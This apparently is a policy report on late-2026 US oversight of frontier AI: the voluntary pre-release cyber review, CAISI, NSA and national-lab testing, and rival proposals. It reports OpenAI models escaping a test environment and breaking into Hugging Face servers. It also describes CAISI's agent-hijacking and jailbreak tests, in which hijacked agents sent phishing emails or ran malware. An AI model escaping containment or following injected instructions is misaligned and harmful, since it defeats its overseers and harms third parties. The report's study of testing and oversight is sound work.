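| Roadmap for access to advanced computing | Science adviser and OMB director | Joint lead | 3 September |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB director | Coordinates with the leads | 3 September |
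| Partnerships to protect companies' AI from theft and attack | Defence, energy and intelligence officials | Gives advice | 3 October |
| Reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | Gives advice | 3 October |
| Strategy for managing AI risks | Defence and intelligence officials | Reviews it before publication | 3 October |
| Standard methods for testing AI | NSA and the director of national intelligence | Reviews them before publication, where appropriate | 3 October |
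| Exceptions to the ban on certain contractors | Agency heads | Receives a report on each one | Within 30 days of each exception |

The computing roadmap is the only task Kratsios helps lead. It must show how national security agencies will get enough computing power for advanced AI, and it should include new high-security facilities and a "test range" for trying out AI systems. The roadmap can influence what the government builds, but it provides no money. Working with OMB improves OSTP's chances of getting the roadmap into the president's budget, but Congress would still have to fund it.

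Kratsios's review of the testing methods may matter more for frontier safety, because a reviewer can ask for a missing test or question a weak one before agencies rely on it. But the memorandum doesn't say whether he can block a document, and some of the methods may remain classified.

Both texts assign these tasks to Kratsios as assistant to the president, not as director of OSTP. He can use OSTP's staff to carry them out, but he may decline to tell a committee whether he objected to the NSA's choice of covered models.

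In public accounts of the order's drafting and withdrawal, ONCD, Wiles, Bessent and Sacks play the main roles, though Kratsios may have influenced it in private. OSTP had led the drafting of the AI Action Plan only a year earlier. But when the most urgent risk was a cyber attack on banks and other critical systems, the White House relied more on its cyber office and on agencies that could test models or defend networks.

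## How does the voluntary review of frontier models before release work?

Section 3 of the June 2026 order outlines a review that developers can choose to go through before they release a powerful new model. Officials completed the detailed rules, known as the framework, by 1 August 2026 and briefed selected companies on them, but the White House decided not to publish them.

### The steps in the order

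The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a plain-text copy of the order, contains no other definition of the term. The designation doesn't depend on the computing power a developer used, which is the test in the FRONTIER Act. A small company could therefore build a covered model, while the review would exclude a much larger model with weak hacking skills.

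The NSA director makes the determination, but the phrase "such a determination" could mean either setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. Mingyan Liu takes it to mean both in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these partners, which are outside organisations that get the model early. A bank or utility, for instance, could use it to find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool. Government access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk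 (misuse by people who are allowed to handle the model).

| Step | Who leads | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the science adviser, and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST) |
| Make the determination on covered models | NSA director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials |
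| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with AI developers | The same officials as for the benchmark |
| Test a covered model for up to 30 days | "The Federal Government"; the order names no agency | Nobody named |
| Choose the trusted partners | The developer and the government | Nobody named |

OSTP is involved only through Kratsios, who is consulted. NIST has a say in the benchmark and the framework but not in the designation, even though it houses CAISI. None of the officials consulted has a veto.

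### What "voluntary" leaves to the developer

Under Section 3(c), officials cannot treat the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Under a preclearance system, a company would need the government's approval for each model before releasing it.

A developer can therefore decline to ask whether its model is covered. It can also refuse access to a covered model, offer 10 days of access instead of 30, or release a model after a worrying test result. The order sets no penalty for any of these choices. An article in Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have gone further, because the order cites no statute that would support a permit system and courts would have blocked one.

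Section 3(c) of the order limits only what officials can do under Section 3. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, and the order gives developers no right to sue if, for example, officials ask for more than 30 days. Any developer deciding whether to volunteer would also have known that the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order.

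Critics on the left and right therefore doubt that the review is really voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made a similar argument in June. Still, refusing a test isn't an offence in itself, so officials who wanted to punish a refusal would have to find another law that fits.

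### An example with dates

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and security companies on 31 March 2027 and to the public on 21 April.

In February, the company asks the government whether the model is likely to be covered. Officials need some evidence to answer, but the order's access provision applies only to models that are already covered. The order doesn't explain whether officials would get a short preliminary test or rely on the company's own results.

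If the model is covered and the developer offers the full 30 days, access starts on 1 March. The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners on 31 March, not from the public release three weeks later. If a developer planned to release directly to the public, the order would provide no date to count back from, so the framework would have to set one.

Government testers then spend March measuring how well the model can attack computer systems. The tasks are classified, but they may resemble the British exercises that Claude Mythos Preview attempted. The order doesn't direct testers to check whether the developer's safeguards would stop a criminal from using those abilities. It also doesn't define a pass or a fail. A high score makes a model covered, but the developer can still sell it.

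If testers find that the model can break into hospital networks without help, officials can share the assessment with the developer and ask it to add safeguards, delay the release or start with fewer partners. They can also strengthen federal systems and send the software flaws they found to GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury clearinghouse that the White House launched in July. They can try to get the model to hospitals' security teams first, since another part of the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals and similar operators use covered models for defence.

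Section 3 doesn't let officials stop the release on 31 March or 21 April. They would need a different legal power if the developer refused to wait.

### Thirty days in a fast release cycle

R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, up to early June. In 2023 the gap was about 170 days. A full access period is therefore about 61% of the typical gap in 2026, compared with about 18% in 2023. The 90 days in the leaked draft would have been longer than the 2026 gap, so a laboratory that offered the maximum could have had two models under review at once.

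This doesn't mean that the review slows developers down by 61%, because a company can prepare its launch while the government tests the model. The company loses time only if partners could otherwise have had the model sooner. Some frontier releases may also fall below the cyber threshold. The tracker is unnamed, so it is hard to know which releases it includes.

The pace may be a bigger problem for the government. If four laboratories each released a covered model every 49 days and offered the full 30 days for review, officials would have two or three models to test at any time. Their findings would also go out of date quickly, since a successor might arrive seven weeks later. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that the industry's speed is a reason to have voluntary agreements, because they at least let somebody measure the risk.

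### The framework that officials didn't publish

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but wouldn't describe it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to an Axios report quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

The administration briefed companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before then, Semafor reported, although the order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". The companies may have given their views earlier without seeing the text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff also attended and that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but doesn't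 specify whether the framework should be public.

Outsiders therefore know the framework mainly from the order and what reporters expected it to contain. Semafor expected it to resemble the tests the government was already running. Axios expected rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property during the access period, but couldn't establish who would qualify as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could. Officials also discussed open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run, but Axios's sources didn't elaborate.

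Several groups tried to get more information. In early August, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the administration (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked what standards the government uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days (U.S. Senate, 2026).

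On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) seeks the framework's full text, the legal authority for it, and the names of companies that officials invited or considered. It also seeks the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE. ONCD replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a court declaration from Protect Democracy (2026).

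Protect Democracy sued all four offices on 1 September. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order the offices to process its requests faster. Winning the motion would speed up the search for records, but the agencies could still argue that the law lets them withhold some of what they find.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump to ask that the framework be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules for frontier AI.

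Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. News coverage up to early December doesn't seem to have reported a release.

### Has the government used it on a named model?

It isn't publicly known whether the NSA director has designated any model as covered. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the agency's deputy director discussed the programme in late August but didn't say which companies were taking part. The headline suggests that the agency may want access to models below the threshold too.

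The best-documented case of government involvement in a release came before the framework was finished. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first give its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

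OpenAI complied with the government's request but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", in a statement quoted by the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). The request went beyond the June order. Under the order, the government's access period ends when trusted partners get the model, and the developer can then release it to the public at any time. With GPT-5.6, the government asked for a delay between the partner release and the public release. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. A written framework could make such decisions more predictable, at least for the companies that have read it.

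### The request about British testers

In September 2026, Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Several articles repeated the story, including ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, but they relied on Politico for the request itself and don't independently confirm it.

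Politico's sources were a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior US official, according to the Greek news site Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The official defended the request as "our policy with every new frontier model" and said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. The White House and OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Politico, and Anthropic declined to comment.

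Some other evidence is consistent with the Politico story. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September. Anthropic had limited that model to American organisations and was coordinating with the US government on wider access. But the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American testers may have had that model earlier, so this is compatible with a rule that they go first, though it does show that the US government hadn't blocked British access to every new model.

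The request was probably real, since a senior official gave reasons for it. It is less clear whether the companies followed it for the models they launched on 22 September, such as Claude Opus 5.5. The order doesn't mention foreign governments. Officials may regard the British institute as one of the "other trusted partners" that should wait, but Section 3 doesn't let them forbid a company from sharing its model with an ally.

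### Does secrecy favour large companies?

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations about the framework. The coalition argues that this could entrench the largest laboratories. Companies that don't know the rules can't plan launches around them and may hesitate to volunteer. Companies had the same worry after the August briefing, when people familiar with it told Semafor that firms that had not been briefed might not opt in.

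The choice of trusted partners raises a similar concern. A security company that gets a covered model weeks before its rivals can use it to improve its products, and the rivals can't find out why officials passed them over. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials granting early access to one party's national committee but not the other's before an election. The order allows early access only for secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, but without published criteria, outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had kept to those purposes. Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

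Most small developers may not need the framework. R&D World judged in June that cheap open-source models were below the threshold for the time being, but the threshold is classified, so a small developer can't check this without asking the government. It's also unclear whether open-source models are eligible. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as applying to models whose code isn't public, but the order makes no such distinction.

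The stronger argument for secrecy is that some of the material could help attackers, which the critics largely accept. The coalition concedes that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, and Protect Democracy isn't asking for the benchmark or the threshold. The critics want the government to publish the procedure, the terms of participation and the criteria for access. The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked why these had to stay private, so the administration may have a better argument that it hasn't made public.

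### A benchmark for cyber risk alone

The June order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, so the model's developer would have no procedure under the order for giving the government early access.

The government can still test for non-cyber dangers outside this review. In October 2026, NIST's recently renamed centre and the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But a bad result on such a test doesn't make a model covered or start a 30-day access period.

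Loss of control overlaps more with cyber risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to an independent investigation cited in Protect Democracy's complaint. A cyber benchmark could detect the skills needed for such an escape, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether a model tends to use them without instructions. Protect Democracy argues that safety researchers can't know whether the framework tests for this kind of incident.

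The narrow scope has some advantages. Thirty days is a short time to test a model thoroughly, and after Mythos officials had clear reasons to focus first on cyber attacks. The order lets the agencies update the benchmark, but only as a measure of cyber capabilities. Adding biology or loss of control to the designation would probably take a new order or a law.

### Tests that outsiders can't check

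Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. For example, a benchmark could be so easy that it makes an ordinary model look dangerous, or it could miss a method of attack that a criminal would use. Nobody outside the small group with access would know. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the framework with bank regulation, where outside auditors understand how the government defines a violation.

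Defenders of secret tests usually argue that developers train models on public ones. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test without getting better at the underlying skill. A public cyber benchmark could also show foreign hackers which abilities American officials worry about most.

This justifies hiding a test's questions, but not everything about the test. Scale kept DualChem's data private but disclosed its size, subject and overall results. The British institute has published its success rates on cyber exercises, which is one reason a delay in its access matters to people outside both governments. The June order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies could disclose similar information without a change to the order.

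Liu suggests letting federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards in secret. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. However, the extra step would take time out of an already short review. The centres would also be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department sponsors them.

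## Who in government can test a frontier model, and with what resources?

OSTP and the other White House offices have no laboratories, so their advice on frontier models depends on tests that agencies or developers run. When officials had to respond to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the public evidence came mainly from Anthropic and a British government institute.

The closest American equivalent of that institute is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department with a budget of about $10 million a year. The NSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories have secrets and equipment that CAISI lacks. During 2026, companies, officials and members of Congress disagreed about which of them should lead.

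### What a tester needs

Anyone can study a model after its release, but a government that wants a warning beforehand needs the developer's cooperation or a law requiring access. Some models are never released. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that laboratories may not disclose what their internal models can do, which leaves officials unsure how capable the most advanced models are. They propose a quarterly government survey of each laboratory's most capable systems, including internal ones.

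The tester also needs people who can design good tests, and designing them has become harder as companies have turned models into agents that carry out long tasks alone. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 account of CAISI's troubles, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it booked the right flight. An agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass that check, so a tester has to examine every step it took. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight.

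Some tests also require classified knowledge. If a model answers a question about nuclear weapon design, only someone who knows the classified answer can tell whether the model is right.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in late 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with AI developers, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks, and on reducing those risks.

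These agreements let government testers find problems while the developer can still fix them easily. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with a known technique to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The agreements are voluntary, though, and give the government no power to demand a model or delay its release.

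In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argued that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre remained the industry's main contact for voluntary testing but was to concentrate on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also took on evaluating foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome for American companies.

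The institute's name changed more than its testing did, since its work under Biden had also included cyber, biological and chemical risks. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that in 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Consortium, the group of outside organisations that advises it on AI measurement, which had grown to about 280 members. Two of the consortium's six new task groups still deal with risks and impacts and with chemical and biological security. It is hard to say what the consortium had achieved before then, because NIST hadn't published records of its meetings, goals or results.

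In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of large developers working with it to five. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, a July profile of the centre's acting director, lists the same five. Meta, which also builds frontier models, isn't among them. The agreements widened the government's access to unreleased models shortly before the June order gave other agencies the leading role on covered models.

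### What the DeepSeek evaluation measured

CAISI's most detailed public work concerns Chinese models. At the end of September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, the report that Obernolte later praised in the House. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them.

CAISI compared the three models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the rest measured security and political bias. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private and built by CAISI with universities and other agencies.

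The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every performance test. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

The security results were more striking. In one test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read while working for a user, a technique known as agent hijacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware in a simulated environment. In another test, CAISI used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model complied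 with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These numbers are useful to a company or agency choosing a model, but they are weaker evidence about how much harm a model could do. A model that agrees to help a criminal may still give poor help, and a company that runs a DeepSeek model can add its own filters. A jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another that is vulnerable to a different one. The results also go out of date quickly, since DeepSeek has released newer models.

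The report's choice of subject is also a limitation. Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI dominates, a conclusion his department had a political interest in reaching. The figures could still be right, but the tests included American models only as a comparison. In 2026 CAISI assessed two more Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, which also notes that the centre has revealed little about how it evaluates models. The public therefore knows more about its findings on Chinese models than about those on unreleased American models, the subject of the June order.

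### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

AP puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The $10 million is slightly more than OSTP's budget and a little over 1% of what the administration requested for NIST in 2027.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has called for at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184, which would put the centre roughly level with the British institute. That budget works out at about $457,000 per person, which presumably includes computing and other costs. At that rate, $10 million would support only about 22 people. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, has recommended $50 million to $100 million, so support for a bigger budget isn't confined to the administration's critics.

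IFP regards its own figure as a minimum. It thinks that managing a response to AI that automates AI research, which particularly concerns it, would take much more. It also considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff inside frontier companies. Those staff could see major research projects and internal models that the government might otherwise learn about only when a company announced them.

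More money alone would not have solved the centre's leadership problem. Collin Burns became its director in April 2026 and left within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

Burns's removal illustrates a difficulty in hiring. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to at a frontier developer. The government has good reason to worry about their loyalties, since they may later evaluate a former employer or its competitors, but an agency could recuse a new director from decisions about the old company. If past work for an unpopular developer is enough to end an appointment, experienced candidates may not apply.

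Chris Fall replaced Burns. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head of CAISI (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He still held both jobs in November.

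CAISI was also losing influence inside the government. When the White House launched the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse in July, Commerce was a named participant, but NDTV described CAISI as "notably absent". Meanwhile, NIST set up another testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. It grades models in selected areas on data that only the programme provides, so developers shouldn't be able to train for the test in advance (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

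### What the NSA can test

The NSA's director also leads US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in cyberspace, so the agency should know much about how skilled attackers work, including unpublished methods. Testers with this knowledge can test whether a model could repeat a real operation, whereas civilian testers usually have to rely on exercises that resemble one.

The NSA's AI Security Center is the office most involved. It is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with defence contractors and private companies. According to press reports that Horizon cites, the AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations and is lending experts to an internal project on how to run commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified systems.

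Under NSPM-11, the AI Security Center is to expand its work with developers by forming partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology, including against "distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a better one. The work could include help with vetting employees, advice on securing data centres, and joint exercises in which testers attack an AI system. This could give the NSA a close view of a company's defences, which matters because a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

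However, the agency's expertise is much narrower than the range of risks from frontier AI. It specializes in breaking into computers, not in biological work such as growing viruses.

### What the national laboratories can test

The case for having the Energy Department test models is clearest for nuclear weapons. Three of its laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on the country's nuclear arsenal and have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their scientists can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear bomb, which CAISI's staff could not do without access to nuclear secrets. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it and the department's nuclear security agency had jointly developed a classifier, a program that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless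 ones.

The laboratories also have supercomputers, at Lawrence Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne. According to Horizon, laboratory supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. Hosting a model there lets staff test it with classified material without sending that material to a company's servers.

Executive Gov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* describes another kind of test, a Sandia project called Scaled Testing for AI Systems that evaluates AI technologies in simulations of critical energy infrastructure. The project does not review frontier models before release. But a realistic simulation of a power grid would be valuable for such a review, since an AI system that works well on an office network may behave differently around industrial equipment.

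| Tester | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Agreements with five developers, and a remit that covers several kinds of risk | Small budget and no permanent director |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Classified knowledge of how attackers break into networks | Little expertise outside cyber risk, and little it can publish |
| Energy Department laboratories | Weapons expertise, classified facilities and very large computers | No task in the June order |

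Outside organisations operate the laboratories, which work for many clients, so someone would also have to decide which laboratory tests which model and who pays. Kratsios was open to giving the laboratories a larger role. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was uncertain, he named the Energy Department, the military and the intelligence agencies as places where the government could test AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

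### Should an intelligence agency or a civilian body lead?

On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI published its own plan for testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) would make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", according to *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026). But OpenAI objected to the choice of the NSA as evaluator.

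Under its plan, Congress would first make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive salaries. The director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member, and CAISI would get access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough experts and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release.

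The evaluation would cover a model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards and the remaining risk. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would visit the largest developers periodically to check internal models and track how much AI was speeding up AI research.

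The range of risks is one argument for a civilian lead. OpenAI wants the national framework to cover cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and AI that improves itself. No intelligence agency specialises in all of these. A central civilian body could bring in the right experts for each test, and OpenAI's proposal would require the national security agencies to lend staff and data to CAISI. IFP proposes a similar division of labour, in which the NSA would supply data from its operations and the CDC, the public health agency, would manage biological risks using CAISI's analysis.

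Another argument for civilian testing is that a civilian agency can publish its methods, let outside scientists look for mistakes, and let foreign governments compare its results with their own. An intelligence agency has to assume that foreign spies will read whatever it publishes. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter also overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

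OpenAI also had practical reasons. Farrell reports that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Politico that CAISI already has "sophisticated testing" and a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also worried that the new benchmark would leave companies unsure when a model would reach the threshold and how closely the NSA would then examine it.

One argument for having the NSA test models is that few civilian bodies can match its knowledge of hacking, the threat that prompted the order. The agency also already has cleared staff and secure buildings, which CAISI would need years to acquire on a large scale. Companies might also protect their models better if the agency testing them could warn when a foreign intelligence service was trying to steal them.

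OpenAI's interests are a reason for some caution about its proposal. It would be subject to the evaluations, and it proposed an evaluator that couldn't stop a release. Its plan would also preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, which OpenAI had sought since 2025. If CAISI ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without a penalty. That protects companies from a slow agency, but with CAISI's budget at $10 million, it could mean that mandatory tests often didn't happen. OpenAI responds that compulsory testing should start only when CAISI is ready, which makes the first stage of its plan the more important one.

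Still, the plan includes obligations that the June order doesn't, such as compulsory tests and published results. OpenAI would also require yearly outside audits of developers. A company that wanted only a weak evaluator would have had little reason to propose these measures.

A third option is an independent, industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for one in July. Such a body could pay higher salaries than the government can, but its work would overlap heavily with CAISI's, and it would probably still depend on the NSA and the laboratories for classified tests.

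The arguments on both sides support a shared system more than a single tester. The NSA is the better judge of a model's most advanced cyber abilities, the weapons laboratories are better judges of its nuclear knowledge, and a civilian centre is better placed to combine the results and explain them to the public. But this works only if the civilian centre has enough staff to question what the other agencies tell it and publishes the results.

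### How the question stood in late 2026

By August 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its own evaluations of how safely AI systems performed, and that month members of Congress began asking why. Its work with partners still produced public results, such as Scale AI's chemistry benchmark in October. The lack of published evaluations weakened one of the main arguments for having a civilian agency lead testing.

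By 12 October the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because a Trump order had renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" across the government. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to change its documents and digital systems to comply with the order.

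More importantly, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Burns and Fall each became director.

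AP reported in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. AP's sources were two former officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department was immediately available to comment on The Information's report, and the White House later didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre. The two reports support each other, but they don't establish how much control Kratsios and Cairncross had in practice.

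If the reports are right, OSTP's director gained direct access to people who test frontier models, which the office had always lacked. He could learn about a dangerous result in hours and ask the testers to look again at something he didn't understand. Supporters of the move told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

Critics worried that officials might alter or suppress findings inconvenient for the technology industry. An adviser who manages the testers may also be slower to notice their mistakes, and Congress may find it harder to question staff who work for the White House. Publishing the results would address much of this concern, since outsiders could compare them with the decisions. But the reports had stopped, leaving outsiders little to compare, and the centre had no permanent director to defend its independence.

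The role of government testing was becoming less clear. Altman and Amodei had been promoting independent evaluation firms to check their companies' safety practices. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what part government testing would play if the largest companies set up internal systems or hired outside evaluators. One reason for government testing is that companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or end the contract. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argued in November that outside firms also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

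Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would settle the dispute largely in the NSA's favour, though the Commerce Department would write the rules. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* sets out the bill's terms, which differ from those of the June order and OpenAI's plan.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Is it compulsory? | What follows from a bad result |
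|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | The NSA director decides which models are covered; the order names no agency for the tests before release | No | The order doesn't say |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI, with help from security agencies | Yes, once CAISI is ready | CAISI recommends changes; the developer decides and publishes its response |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Yes | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations before release |

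The bill would give the NSA 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether a model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons or serious cyber threats. That work would require expertise like that of the national laboratories. As in OpenAI's plan, a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill went to two House committees with only weeks left before the new Congress.

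In November, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched the country's first state-run AI testing programme, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. More than 80 scientists will contribute through a centre at Binghamton University, using computing power from a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. The state has far more visible computing resources than CAISSI, but the centre can study only what companies have made public. The five developers' agreements with the federal government therefore remain more useful for testing unreleased models.

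## Can the White House bind AI developers without a new law?

A president can impose a duty on a private company only under a power from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Two administrations have used existing statutes to bind frontier AI developers. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supply, to make developers report on their largest models. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict foreign access to an Anthropic model, and the company took the model offline worldwide.

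The leading case on this rule dates from 1952. Harry Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel during the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither a statute nor his position as commander in chief gave him that power. In a separate opinion that courts still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

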